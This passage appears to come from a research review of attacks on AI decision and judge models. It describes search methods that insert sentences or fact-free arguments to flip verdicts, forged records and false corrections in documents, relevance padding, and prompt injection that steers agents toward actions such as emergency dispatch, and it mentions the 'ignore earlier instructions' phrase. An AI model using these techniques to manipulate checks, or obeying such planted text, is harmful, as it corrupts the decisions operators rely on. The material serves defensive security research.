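
A language model, Gemma4-12B, writes the additions. It receives the question, the correct answer and the target, which is the wrong answer to which the attacked model assigns the highest probability. It then writes one sentence and chooses where to insert it. It is instructed to make a concrete link between a detail already in the text and some distinctive property of the target, such as a motive or a physical feature. Software rejects sentences that openly state which answer is correct. A second call to Gemma, which isn't given the target, checks that the text reads naturally and that the right answer hasn't changed. Only additions that pass both checks go to the attacked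 model.

Each round has room for 16 new additions. In later rounds, four start afresh and the other twelve mostly extend the additions that have come closest to success. The search measures closeness by the same kind of margin as the Slot Attack, and an addition whose margin is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be extended. After four rounds, the search has made at most 64 queries and inserted at most four sentences.

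Xu and colleagues attacked Jev 1.13 and three small, publicly downloadable systems using 100 test items from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover exam questions, reasoning about stories and social situations, legal arguments, questions with several correct answers, and choosing a software tool. Of the three small systems, OpenSourceJev and the plain Qwen scorer run on the same language model but calculate probabilities differently, while Von is a separate decision model.

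| System | Correct verdicts attacked | One neutral sentence | One sentence written for the target | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 508 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% |
| Von | 328 | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 285 | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% |

The same writer produced the neutral sentences without being given the target. The results with these sentences show that extra text alone seldom produces the chosen wrong answer. The successful additions to Jev's records were short, with a median of 31 words. Additions succeeded on 45.5% of the verdicts for which Jev had initially given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9.

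One item asks about a concept in climate ethics, and Jev gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97. Adding one sentence about consequences for later generations, a related issue that the question doesn't ask about, raised the target answer's probability to 0.54. Two earlier sentences on the same topic had failed. One raised the target's probability only from 0.01 to 0.09, and the other raised the probability of the correct answer instead. A person reading the three sentences would have had trouble guessing which one would work.

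Much of the success comes from repeated attempts. When the writer started afresh each time and received no feedback, up to 64 single-sentence attempts flipped 48.0% of Jev's verdicts.

Xu and colleagues also tested how much the attacker gains from seeing probabilities, which the Slot Attack experiments left open. On 140 of Jev's verdicts, a search that used probabilities to choose which additions to extend succeeded on 63.6%, and one that used only the returned answers succeeded on 56.4%. Both searches used probabilities to pick the target and decide when to stop, so an attacker who never sees them might do somewhat worse than 56.4%. Even so, hiding the probabilities would probably not stop this attack.

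An attacker without access to Jev could prepare the text on another model. Additions developed on the three downloadable models produced the target answer on Jev in 24% to 25% of cases, with no further search. The attacker would still need to know the question and the answer options.

### The dispute over the added facts

Xu and colleagues' annotators accepted 91.6% of 250 successful additions, but when Wang and colleagues ran the published code on Jev, only 24 of their 125 successes passed their check. Ninety-nine of the 125 added new facts about the case. Counting only the 24 that passed lowers the attack's success rate on 221 records from 56.6% to 10.9%.

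Wang and colleagues checked whether the added text contained any new fact, while Xu and colleagues checked only whether it changed the answer. In a murder mystery, for example, a sentence saying that one suspect once took fencing lessons adds a new fact but doesn't necessarily make that suspect the murderer. The same addition can therefore pass one check and fail the other, so 91.6% and 24 out of 125 could both be accurate.

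Wang and colleagues argue that a verdict that changes in response to new facts "may well be correct". That is possible, but they don't establish how often it happened, and their two annotators barely agreed on whether the added texts would change the right answer. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed much more, with a kappa of 0.79 on whether the original answer was still the only correct one. They also judged 100 additions that had failed to flip a verdict, without knowing which these were, and accepted 93.0% of them. If the attack worked mostly by changing the right answer, the annotators should have accepted noticeably fewer of the successful additions.

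However, the task may have made it easier for the annotators to say yes. They had to confirm an answer they knew was the original. Some of the questions also came from graduate-level exams or involved legal arguments, where a non-specialist might not notice that a new fact had made another answer equally good.

The choice of records explains little of the gap. Xu and colleagues drew their 250 examples from all four systems and all seven datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues used only Jev and three datasets. Excluding film reviews barely changes the result, with 12 of the remaining 65 successes in the rerun passing the check (18%), compared with 19% overall. Film reviews accounted for nearly half of the rerun's successes, but they are a poor test of the method because a sentence inserted into a review becomes part of what the model has to rate.

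MuSR, the only dataset both teams used, consists of long stories with questions such as who committed a murder. The attack succeeded on it about equally often in both studies, so the rerun seems faithful. But only 2 of the rerun's 40 successes on MuSR passed the check for new facts, the lowest share of the three datasets.

The model that wrote the additions can't explain much of the difference between the two teams' results either, since both teams used Gemma4-12B to write and check them, with the same sampling settings. However, Wang and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning mode, which might have made its checks less thorough.

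Some of the gap may come from the strictness of their check, in which a different language model, gpt-6.1-sol, found new facts in 79% of the successes from the rerun. Their two annotators reviewed 30 of these successes and agreed that 17 (57%) involved a new fact. Excluding those 17 leaves 13 of the 30, and also excluding those where only one annotator found a new fact leaves 4. Applying these shares to all the successes would put the attack's success rate at roughly 25% or 8%. The sample is small, but most of the successes on this material probably did involve new facts.

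The difference in criteria therefore accounts for most of the disagreement. It matters most for stories like those in MuSR, where the right answer is whichever one the clues support best. Each new clue changes the balance of evidence a little, and people can reasonably disagree about when it has changed enough to make a different answer right. Annotators would have to judge the same additions by both criteria to determine how many of the flips are reasoning errors.

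The operator is vulnerable either way, because an outsider has changed the verdict with invented material. But the dispute affects the choice of remedy. If the invented fact would justify the new verdict if it were true, better reasoning would not prevent the error, and the operator has to check the fact. Otherwise, a model that reasons better might keep its original verdict.

### False claims in the form of records

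Natural background text is a weak attack without a search. Wang, Li and colleagues also found this when they removed the methods of persuasion from *S1-EC*, the attack that first practises on similar tasks. A language model that only wrote natural-sounding text changed Jev 1.14's correct verdicts on 9.0% of tasks in one benchmark and 3.1% in another. The attack succeeded on 45.5% and 53.3% of tasks when it used the methods without practice, and on 70.5% and 65.1% when it used both.

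They call the added text a misleading segment. It competes with the original evidence, which stays unchanged. Of their eleven methods, false security alerts, claims that a task is already complete, and invented log entries with times and dates are false evidence in the strict sense. The overall rates also include forged policies and review notes, so they don't show how well false claims about the case would work alone.

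Text that resembles a log or a database field may be more convincing because models usually treat such text as another program's output. The comparison can't confirm this, because the methods differed in what the text claimed as well as how it looked.

The same attack succeeded on only 4.0% and 2.1% of tasks against Qwen-3.8-flash, an ordinary language model that writes text. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that differences in size, design or the way the model produces its answer could be responsible. The Slot Attack worked far more often on GPT-6 Luna than on Jev, so it is too early to conclude that general models resist false evidence better than decision models do.

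In a simulated customer service system, Jev had to allow, block or escalate an agent's proposed action, and the attacker could alter only a note that Jev read. The attack changed 45.3% of Jev's decisions in 150 tasks, and 17.3% of the tasks ended in a forbidden action. Some of the other changes blocked harmless actions, so false evidence can also help someone who only wants to obstruct a service.

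### Padding and unrelated text

Website owners used to repeat popular search terms on their pages to rank higher in search results. The repeated terms were false evidence that a page dealt with a subject. Language models now also judge relevance by scoring how well a passage answers a search query, and researchers have tried the same technique on them.

In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), Tamber and Lin inserted queries or their main words into random passages and strings of random words. They asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both from 2024, to score the results for relevance from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or more to at most 1.0% of the passages in any test, and Llama to at most 2.9%. Alaofi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that such insertions could sometimes fool GPT-4, so their effect may depend on the model.

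Padding worked much better on embedding models, which turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and rank passages by how close the lists are. BGE-base, one such model, ranked a random passage among the top five results in 42.9% of cases when the passage began with the query repeated three times. For strings of random words, the figure was 74.6%. Search systems often use an embedding model to select the passages that a language model then reads, so padding can still help an attacker get a text to the language model.

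In the reverse test, Tamber and Lin inserted an unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage. GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of these passages a perfect score and 97.9% at least a 2. A second unrelated sentence made no clear difference. Llama was stricter, giving 22.6% a perfect score and 59.5% at least a 2 when one sentence was inserted. Both judges also generally failed to lower the score when the inserted sentence was potentially hateful.

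These scores are less clearly errors than a high score for random words would be. A passage with one stray sentence usually still answers the query, and 2 may be a fair score for it. The attack works because the operator treats a judgment about relevance as permission to show the whole passage. An advertiser can attach an advertisement to a good answer without saying anything false about the subject. Asking the model separately whether the passage contains unsuitable content would address this more directly than scoring relevance more strictly.

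### False values in industrial documents

Companies also use language models to turn suppliers' data sheets, inspection notes and shipping lists into standard records that other software reads. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested six such tasks. Two include a classification that counts as a verdict: a chemical's hazard class and a shipment's customs code. The others involve product records, maintenance orders, suppliers' offers and quality reports.

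Watson and colleagues used five synthetic documents for each task. They planted five kinds of text in the documents or in the prompt, and report 3,000 trials on five models. (They describe using three wordings of each kind, which would give 4,500 trials. The reported number fits two wordings.) Overall, 65.1% of the trials succeeded.

| What the planted text was for | Success, lowest to highest task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
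|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the instructions | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |
| Leaving information out | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Falsifying information | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Breaking the required format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Leaking information | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |

(The figure for omissions on GPT-4o is derived from its average of 55.8% over the five kinds.) Falsification was the most successful kind on every task. The contrast is clearest on Claude Sonnet, which never followed an override but often failed against falsification. The version is uncertain because the list of models gives Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the results give Claude Sonnet 5. The other three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and attacks on them succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials.

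A program counted a trial as a success if the model's output contained a marker from the planted text. Watson and colleagues didn't check whether the rest of the output was correct, or whether the models filled in the records correctly without an attack. A search for markers can also count a warning as a success. In one case, Claude Sonnet entered the real price of $11,040 and noted that the document contained an instruction to change it to $0.01. If the program searched for the false price anywhere in the output, it would have counted this correct response as a successful attack. Watson and colleagues don't say how they scored such cases, so the 45% for Claude Sonnet may be too high.

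Watson and colleagues explain that the falsification texts told the model a piece of information was wrong and needed changing. The texts combined a claim with a request, so they weren't pure false evidence either. The researchers suggest that models comply because users often make corrections of this kind. The results therefore show that a false correction works better than an order to ignore the instructions, but they are weaker evidence of how models respond to a false figure that comes without any request.

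Half the trials also added the text to the end of the prompt, which requires access that a supplier wouldn't have. These trials succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% when the text was somewhere in the document. For falsification, the published averages imply a gap of roughly 14 percentage points.

In these tests, the document still contained the true value, and the model had to choose between two conflicting statements. A dishonest supplier could instead write only the false value. A model asked to copy the value into a record would then be correct to copy the false one, and nothing in the document would reveal the lie.

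### Who has to check the claim

Watson and colleagues recommend that companies compare several sources before a value enters the final record. Only the operator can arrange this, and it helps with some claims more than others. A bank can look up whether it has paid a refund, and an employer can ask the issuing body about a licence, but nobody can verify what an adviser told a customer in an unrecorded telephone call.

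When nobody can check a claim, the operator has to decide in advance which actions it can trigger. A bank can reasonably send a complaint to its mortgage team on the customer's word, because someone there will read it and can forward it if it belongs elsewhere. An operator has much less reason to close a security alert on the word of whoever edited the file. If the operator lets a model do that anyway, the operator's design is at fault, even if the model weighs the text sensibly.

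The model can discount some false evidence if the application tells it who wrote each statement. Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 records whose correct verdict followed from a fixed rule. They added 42 statements from people without authority over the facts, including false facts, new readings of the rule and unsupported conclusions. Jev followed 11.9% of these statements. The largest of three versions of kev, a downloadable decision model, followed none, while Laya followed 56.2%. The statements were simple and had not been refined through search, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

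In *JevOut*, by contrast, the added sentences had no label and could appear in the middle of the record, so Jev had no means of identifying them as someone else's. Wang and colleagues argue that the application must record the source of each text when it enters the system. Once an outsider's statement is in the record without a label, neither the model nor a later check that relies on sources can distinguish it from the operator's data.

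## Arguments that change a verdict without adding a fact

An outsider's text can change a model's verdict even when it is labelled as external and contains no claim that needs checking. Wang and colleagues asked Jev to rate a sarcastic film review, which included the phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys", from 0 (most negative) to 4 (most positive). The correct level was 1, and Jev gave a score of 0.50. They then added two comments below the review, both labelled as external, that interpreted the phrase as praise. The score rose to 2.01, which counts as neutral.

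The starting score lies exactly between the two lowest levels, so Jev's first answer was only just correct. That does little to weaken the example, because the comments raised the score by about 1.5 levels, past the whole range for level 1.

Comments like these are fact-invariant, meaning they state no new fact about the case, give no command and claim no authority. LEVER produces them automatically.

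### Four ways to argue about fixed facts

Argumentation theory treats a decision as a conclusion inferred from premises. An opponent can deny a premise, dispute that the conclusion follows, or argue for a different conclusion. In theories of practical reasoning, which deal with what to do, an opponent can also challenge the goal or value that the decision serves.

A commenter who can't change the facts can't deny a premise, so Wang and colleagues replaced that attack with a new reading of a fact already in the record. They kept the other attacks largely unchanged and call the resulting kinds of argument "levers".

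| Lever | What it attacks | What the comment does | A successful comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | a premise | rereads a fact in the record | a character's skill at slaying beasts suits her to fighting monsters, not to hunting treasure |
| Inference | the step from facts to conclusion | adds a condition, a step or an exception | the rules concern registration and insurance, so a US licence alone isn't enough to drive |
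| Criterion | the goal | reinterprets the test that the question applies | a search for a phone should go by where the story last places it |
| Alternative | the conclusion | makes a wrong answer look better supported | a deposit box is a more final and secure place for keys than a nightstand |

The earlier argument that an expired key isn't a "real" credential would use the criterion lever. The deposit box example shows how close a reinterpretation can come to adding a fact. If the story doesn't say that the keys stayed in the box, calling the box their final place is nearly a claim about what happened.

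### How LEVER writes and tests comments

A small language model, Gemma4-12B, writes the comments, proposing four at a time. It receives the record, the question, the definition of one lever, any comments already added, and feedback on which comments moved the verdict. It also receives the correct verdict, to show which direction is wrong.

The same model, with separate instructions, acts as the verifier. It checks each proposed comment for new facts and the other violations that the independent check covers, and only comments that pass are shown to Jev. The verifier isn't given the correct verdict, the attacker's goal or Jev's answers, so it can't favor comments that help the attack. It can still make mistakes, though, and a comment containing a new fact that it missed is probably more likely to work. Such comments are therefore likely to be more common among the successes than among all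 the comments the verifier admits.

The search builds a tree that starts from the unaltered record, with each branch adding one or more comments. At every step it chooses the combination of branch and lever with the highest value of

$$p - 0.05\,b + g + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T+1)}{k+1}}$$

Here $p$ measures how close the branch has come to a wrong verdict, adjusted for the type of question. The search has extended that branch $b$ times, and the lever has brought an average progress of $g$ so far. The last term is a bonus for rarely used levers, where $k$ counts the uses of the lever and $T$ counts all extensions of the tree.

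After six extensions, the search gives a bonus of 0.70 to a lever it has never tried and 0.35 to one it has used three times. On the same branch, it chooses the used lever only if that lever's average progress is more than 0.35 higher.

The search stops at the first margin flip, a wrong verdict that is clear of the boundary. It then tries removing each comment in turn and leaves out any that isn't needed for the flip.

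### Results on six models

LEVER flipped 75 of the 216 correct verdicts it attacked on Jev 1.13 (34.7%). Counting only the 65 flips that passed the independent check, the rate was 30.1%. Successful attacks took 14.3 queries on average and at most 64.

| Dataset | Task | Verdicts attacked | Flipped | Flipped and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | answer a question about a long story | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
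| BoolQ | answer a yes/no question about a passage | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| SST-5 | rate a film review on five levels | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |

More than half of the successes come from MuSR, so the overall rate of about a third doesn't describe any of the three tasks well.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack on five decision models that anyone can download. They compared each with Jev using only records that both models had initially judged correctly.

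| Model | Flipped | Jev on the same records |
|---|---|---|
| strands-decider | 67% | 30% |
| kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 62% | 31% |
| laya | 54% | 15% |
| kev, 4 billion parameters | 48% | 29% |
| kev, 9 billion parameters | 47% | 28% |

Laya can't process documents as long as the MuSR stories, so its row covers only the two datasets on which Jev's verdicts were harder to change. The middle-sized version of kev resisted the arguments better than the smallest, but the largest did no better than the middle-sized one.

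### What the levers contribute

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time on 59 of the records. The complete attack flipped 21, 24 and 22 verdicts in three runs. It still flipped 21 when the lever was chosen at random and 19 when the writer received no feedback, so the details of the search matter little.

Without the levers, the writer had only a general instruction to write whatever remark seemed most likely to work, and the number of flips fell from 21 to 5. The writer often invented facts, and the verifier rejected every opening comment on 31 of the 59 records. The levers therefore help at least partly by keeping a small model within the rules, so the drop doesn't show how much more persuasive they are than other arguments that add no facts.

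When the researchers removed the verifier but kept the levers, flips rose to 30, of which 21 passed the independent check. With the complete attack, about 20 passed. The verifier therefore barely changed the number of fact-invariant successes and mainly prevented flips that failed the check, so a real attacker would have no reason to use one.

The criterion lever was the strongest. Its average progress was two to four times that of any other lever, and it accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment.

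When a stronger model, gpt-6-luna, wrote the comments instead of Gemma4-12B, the share of verdicts flipped by comments that passed the check rose from 34% to 58%. Only 3 of its 37 successful comments failed the check. The 30.1% for the full set of records therefore applies to an attacker who uses a small, free model.

### Checks on the successful comments

The two graduate students reviewed successful attacks without knowing which method had produced each text. At least one student found a violation in 3 of the 30 randomly chosen LEVER successes (10%), close to the 13% that the independent check rejected. The students never both found the same violation in a text, and neither found a command or a claim of authority.

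The audit supports the claim that the comments add no facts. It can't directly confirm that the new verdicts are wrong, because the students showed little agreement on whether the added text would change the right answer. The claim that the new verdicts are wrong still depends on the invariance argument.

The flips are also stable. Wang and colleagues sent each of the 75 successful texts to Jev five more times, and 72 produced a wrong verdict every time. For 71 of the 75, Jev also gave the correct verdict on the unaltered record in at least four of five repeats. Resending an unaltered record changed 1.4% of verdicts, and adding a neutral note changed the same share. Random variation therefore explains very few of the successes.

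### Opinions without reasons

A commenter may not need an argument to change a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed note, taken from an early version of JevAdvBench, in which an outside observer gives a wrong answer as a personal view, without a reason. In a single attempt, the note flipped 50.0% of the MuSR verdicts, 5.3% of the film ratings and none of the BoolQ verdicts.

The LEVER results have been taken to show that targeted arguments can change verdicts that a bare opinion can't. The results on BoolQ, where LEVER flipped 22.0% of verdicts, support this. On MuSR, the advantage of arguments is less clear. LEVER reached 65.7% there, but it had many attempts and could succeed with any wrong answer, whereas the note stating a bare opinion had one attempt and named a wrong answer chosen at random. For questions like those in MuSR, an outsider without any software could do considerable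 damage just by stating an opinion.

Flawed arguments can also change a verdict. In one test by Hu and colleagues, a bank customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev correctly chooses the option "limit". After someone adds an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev chooses "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. The success rate of flawed arguments in that benchmark stayed at about 77% when Hu and colleagues excluded the 17 texts that contained typical command words, so hidden commands don't explain it. The arguments weren't labeled as external, so the rate isn't comparable with LEVER's.

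Some attackers use rhetoric rather than facts. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) covers seven such techniques, including flattery, pity and the claim that most people agree.

Persuasion techniques may matter less than a reason that fits the case. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation supporting the answer. Ordinary explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5. Generic text that gave no reason for the particular answer made the models slightly more likely to reject that answer.

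The models also rejected fewer right answers when an explanation came with them. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its reluctance to accept an answer, $c$:

$$d' = z(w) - z(r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(w) + z(r)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, $r$ is the share of right answers that it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Averaged over the 14 models, an ordinary explanation lowered $w$ from 42.4% to 29.7% and $r$ from 23.3% to 12.6%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a $d'$ of 0.54 before and 0.61 after, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The models distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accepted more of both.

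The explanations could contain false claims about the image, so this is only indirect evidence about fact-invariant comments. A similar test of LEVER would need comments that argue for the correct answer on records that Jev got wrong.

### Why vague questions are more exposed

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much the question leaves open. A BoolQ passage often settles its question, so a commenter has little to reinterpret. In a MuSR story, the reader has to weigh clues without being told how much each one counts.

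*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents an economic theory of persuaders who offer an interpretation of facts the listener already knows. In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success, and starts with no view of what it is, estimates a 57% chance for the sixth company. The entrepreneur argues that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

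The entrepreneur's story also fits the past better, even if it is false. With $\theta$ as the chance of success, the probabilities of the observed sequence under the two interpretations are

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta \approx 0.017 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta \approx 0.083$$

A listener who prefers whichever interpretation makes the facts less surprising will choose the wrong interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that people are easier to persuade when they are open to more interpretations, as they are when a question is vague.

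Another study of Jev, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar divide between tasks. It tested forged parts of the structured input that an application sends to Jev, not arguments. None of the eight forgeries got a harmful request past Jev when it checked for listed hazards. When Jev had to judge whether an e-mail was phishing, forged verdicts made it pass 19% to 29% of the e-mails it had flagged. But the two tasks also had different thresholds. A harmful request passed only if its probability fell below 0.35 on each of four questions, while an e-mail needed only one probability to fall below 0.5.

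The film reviews fit the explanation less well. Rating the tone of a review takes overall judgment, yet LEVER's success rate there was the lowest of the three. The required margin explains part of this, but even when flips of any size are counted, the rate is 43.1%, well below the rate for MuSR. The datasets also differ in length, type of question and Jev's initial accuracy. Wang and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by attacking the same records under both a vague question and a precise one.

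They still recommend writing explicit thresholds and definitions into the question. For the leaked key, an operator could specify that "real credential" includes expired keys, which would rule out one reinterpretation. This is sensible advice, but *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that decision models, including Jev, can follow an answer's name even when its definition says something else. An operator therefore also has to choose names that fit the definitions.

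### Cheap talk, framing and human judgment

Wang and colleagues draw on two ideas about human decisions to explain why the comments work. The first is cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. In the original model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then acts. If their interests are completely opposed, the outcome is no better for either than if the sender had sent a meaningless message, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A language model that gives weight to an opponent's messages can therefore be exploited.

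People don't always follow this theory. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too much.

Cheap-talk theory also assumes that the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. A LEVER comment contains only an interpretation of a record that Jev has already received. The theory gives a good reason to distrust a stranger's unverifiable claims, but it doesn't explain why an interpretation of known facts is persuasive.

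Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people can be persuaded without new facts. Investors and advisers saw the same ten-year record of a company's successes and failures, and the investors knew that the adviser had no further information. The advisers' explanations still moved the investors' estimates in the direction that paid the adviser. In a separate treatment, investors had to choose between the true explanation and one that an adviser had invented, and they chose the invented one 49% of the time. None of three measures meant to protect investors brought their average estimate closer to the truth.

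The second idea is the framing effect, in which describing the same choice differently leads to a different decision. In the classic experiment, 72% of people chose a certain outcome over a gamble when the outcomes were described as gains, and 22% did when they were described as losses. Language models can be just as sensitive to framing. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. The models chose the same option in 4.3% of trials with one description and 68.8% with the other.

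LEVER's comments add an argument and leave the original description in place, so they aren't quite framing in this sense. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that research on language models often fails to separate framing from persuasion.

Jev also responds to framing differently from people. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it the classic framing problem, and it chose the certain outcome in 100% of responses when the outcomes were described as gains and 97% when they were described as losses. The probability it assigned to the gamble changed much more, rising by 34 percentage points under the loss description. In an edited version of the problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human pattern.

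Jev showed a similar inconsistency when tested on the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. It was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version of the problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an adapted one. Jev may have succeeded on the well-known version partly because the problem appeared in its training data.

Findings about human bias are therefore a poor guide to which comments will change a model's verdict. Giving a model more information won't necessarily make its verdict less sensitive to wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read extra facts before choosing, but the gap between gain and loss wording fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and reading limit. The paper recommends testing the particular model and prompt with the question worded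 in more than one way.

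## Whether structured output prevents manipulation

An operator can't control what outsiders write, but can control which answers the model is able to give. A model that must pick from a menu can't be talked into writing anything else, and it is tempting to conclude that nobody can manipulate it. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. The model can return only an answer that is on the menu.
2. The attacker wants an output that isn't on the menu.
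3. So the attack fails.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is very secure for a decision model. Such a model scores each option, and software discards everything else before turning the scores into probabilities. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* explains that this holds for any input and any weights, so no added text can change that. The second premise is true of some attackers, but not of one who wants a different verdict.

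TypeSafe AI's documentation, as Birur and colleagues quote it, describes Jev as "type-safe by construction", with every output "constrained to the supplied options". This is true, but it describes only the form of the output, and TypeSafe doesn't claim that Jev resists manipulation. Li and colleagues point out that the documentation lists nine known weaknesses, including that adversarial content can change Jev's answers, though it gives no figures.

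The argument for structured output is most persuasive when it is about limiting damage. An operator who knows every possible answer can work out beforehand what harm each could do, and exclude any that are too dangerous. This isn't possible with a chat model that replies in free text.

### Attacks that a menu stops

Some attackers might try to make a model reveal information, such as the operator's instructions or another customer's data. If the model can only choose one of eight options, each answer reveals at most three bits, and only to an attacker who can see it. The reported probabilities could reveal somewhat more, but extracting a document this way would be very slow.

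Other attackers want their instructions to reach the next program in the chain. Wang and colleagues noted that a free-text reply can carry those instructions there. A decision model passes on only an option that the operator wrote.

A fixed list of options also rules out unlisted actions. If an agent's next step must be either "reply to the customer" or "close the ticket", no message can turn that choice into a bank transfer. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev on such choices in 54,060 calls, and it never returned an unlisted action.

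These protections apply only as far as the schema limits the output to predefined values. If the schema includes a free-text field for the model's reasons, an attacker can use it to leak data or pass on instructions.

### Why a menu doesn't stop a flip

Someone who wants a leaked key ignored wants the model to answer "placeholder or test". The operator can't remove that option, because many findings really are dummy keys and the model's job is to identify them. Most useful sets of options have the same problem, because when answers lead to different consequences, somebody will usually prefer the wrong one.

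The arithmetic shows why the restriction itself gives no help here. If the model gives option $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_i}{p_k} = e^{z_i - z_k}$$

The ratio between the probabilities of two permitted answers depends only on those answers' scores. Excluding other outputs from the normalizing sum raises both probabilities by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

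Suppose someone has added text below the leaked key. A model free to reply in any way might then give "placeholder or test" a probability of 50%, "real credential" 20%, and all other replies 30% (these figures are invented). If software excludes the other replies, the two remaining answers rise to 71% and 29%, so the wrong one is still ahead.

Some of the replies that structured output excludes might have been useful. A chat model can point out that a document contains an instruction addressed to it, as Claude Sonnet did when it recorded the right price in Watson and colleagues' test. A decision model can do this only if the operator includes an option for suspicious records, and the attacker's text can steer the model away from that option too.

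This calculation covers only the effect of restricting the output. Developers also train decision models for their task, which changes the scores themselves. Only experiments can show whether this training makes a model easier or harder to manipulate.

### Restricting the output is not marking the input

A fixed list of allowed answers limits what the model can output. Marking part of the input as untrusted data is a separate measure, meant to reduce that text's influence on the result. Wu and Lim draw the same distinction and observe that restricting the output leaves the influence of untrusted text an open question.

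Constraining a model's output is easy to confuse with separating the question from the evidence, because decision interfaces often appear to do both. A developer sends Jev the question in one field and the evidence in another, but the model may still treat the contents of both fields the same way. In the security-log study, combining marked input with constrained output didn't stop forged claims of authority.

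In a relevant test, Lan and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each of about 1,200 items and tried to produce it with four short texts. They appended the texts, one at a time, to the evidence and separately to the operator's question. The texts were a plain command, a request to check that the answer is the chosen one, a note naming the chosen answer, and repetition of that answer. The table shows how often at least one of the four texts produced the chosen answer.

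| Decision model | Text in the evidence | Text in the operator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 41.9% | 30.5% |
| KEV | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| AutoTrust | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| OpenJEV | 62.4% | 74.8% |
| Bosun | 39.6% | 15.1% |
| Liquid D1 | 12.1% | 15.7% |

On four of the six models, the texts worked better in the evidence than in the question. They should have worked better in the question if the models reliably took instructions from it and only information from the evidence. The position of the text within the input might explain some of this, so the result doesn't show how the models handle the two fields internally. But it gives operators good reason not to assume that a separate field protects the verdict.

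An outsider can use only the attacks in the first column, where success rates range from 12% to 62% across the six models. All six return only permitted answers, so the restriction on answers can't explain the difference between them.

### The best evidence that typed decisions help

Wu and Lim, of Nanyang Technological University, report the lowest attack success rates. They combined 30 harmful requests from InjecAgent, a 2024 collection of attacks on agents, with 17 ordinary user tasks to get 510 cases. Each case stops just after an agent reads a tool result containing the attacker's request. Jev 1.13 receives the user's request, the actions taken so far and the tool result, then chooses whether to finish the user's task, call the same tool again, or do what the attacker asked.

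With the original attack texts, Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%). It never chose that action when the texts began with the common order to ignore earlier instructions. In a separate test with repeated calls, that order lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 3.2 percentage points, although similar phrases strengthen attacks on some text-generating agents.

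Wu and Lim then used a program to improve each text. It could combine six openings, four endings and three settings for how often to repeat the request, which gave 72 versions. It kept a new version if Jev's reported probability for the attacker's action rose by at least 0.01. A success had to appear in at least three of five fresh calls. After 24 queries, the average of the best probabilities had roughly doubled, from 0.043 to 0.084, and the number of successes had risen from 9 to only 18 (3.5%).

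The attack succeeded in 14 of the 17 cases where the harmful request was to dispatch emergency services, but in only 4 of the other 493. Perhaps a call for emergency help seems worth acting on whatever the user wanted. The 3.5% average would greatly understate the risk for an operator whose agent can make such calls.

Wu and Lim also grouped the cases by how close Jev was to choosing the attacker's action and by how much of the tool's result the attacker had written.

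| Lead of the safe action before the search | Attacker's text within a larger result | Result mostly written by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less, or behind | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

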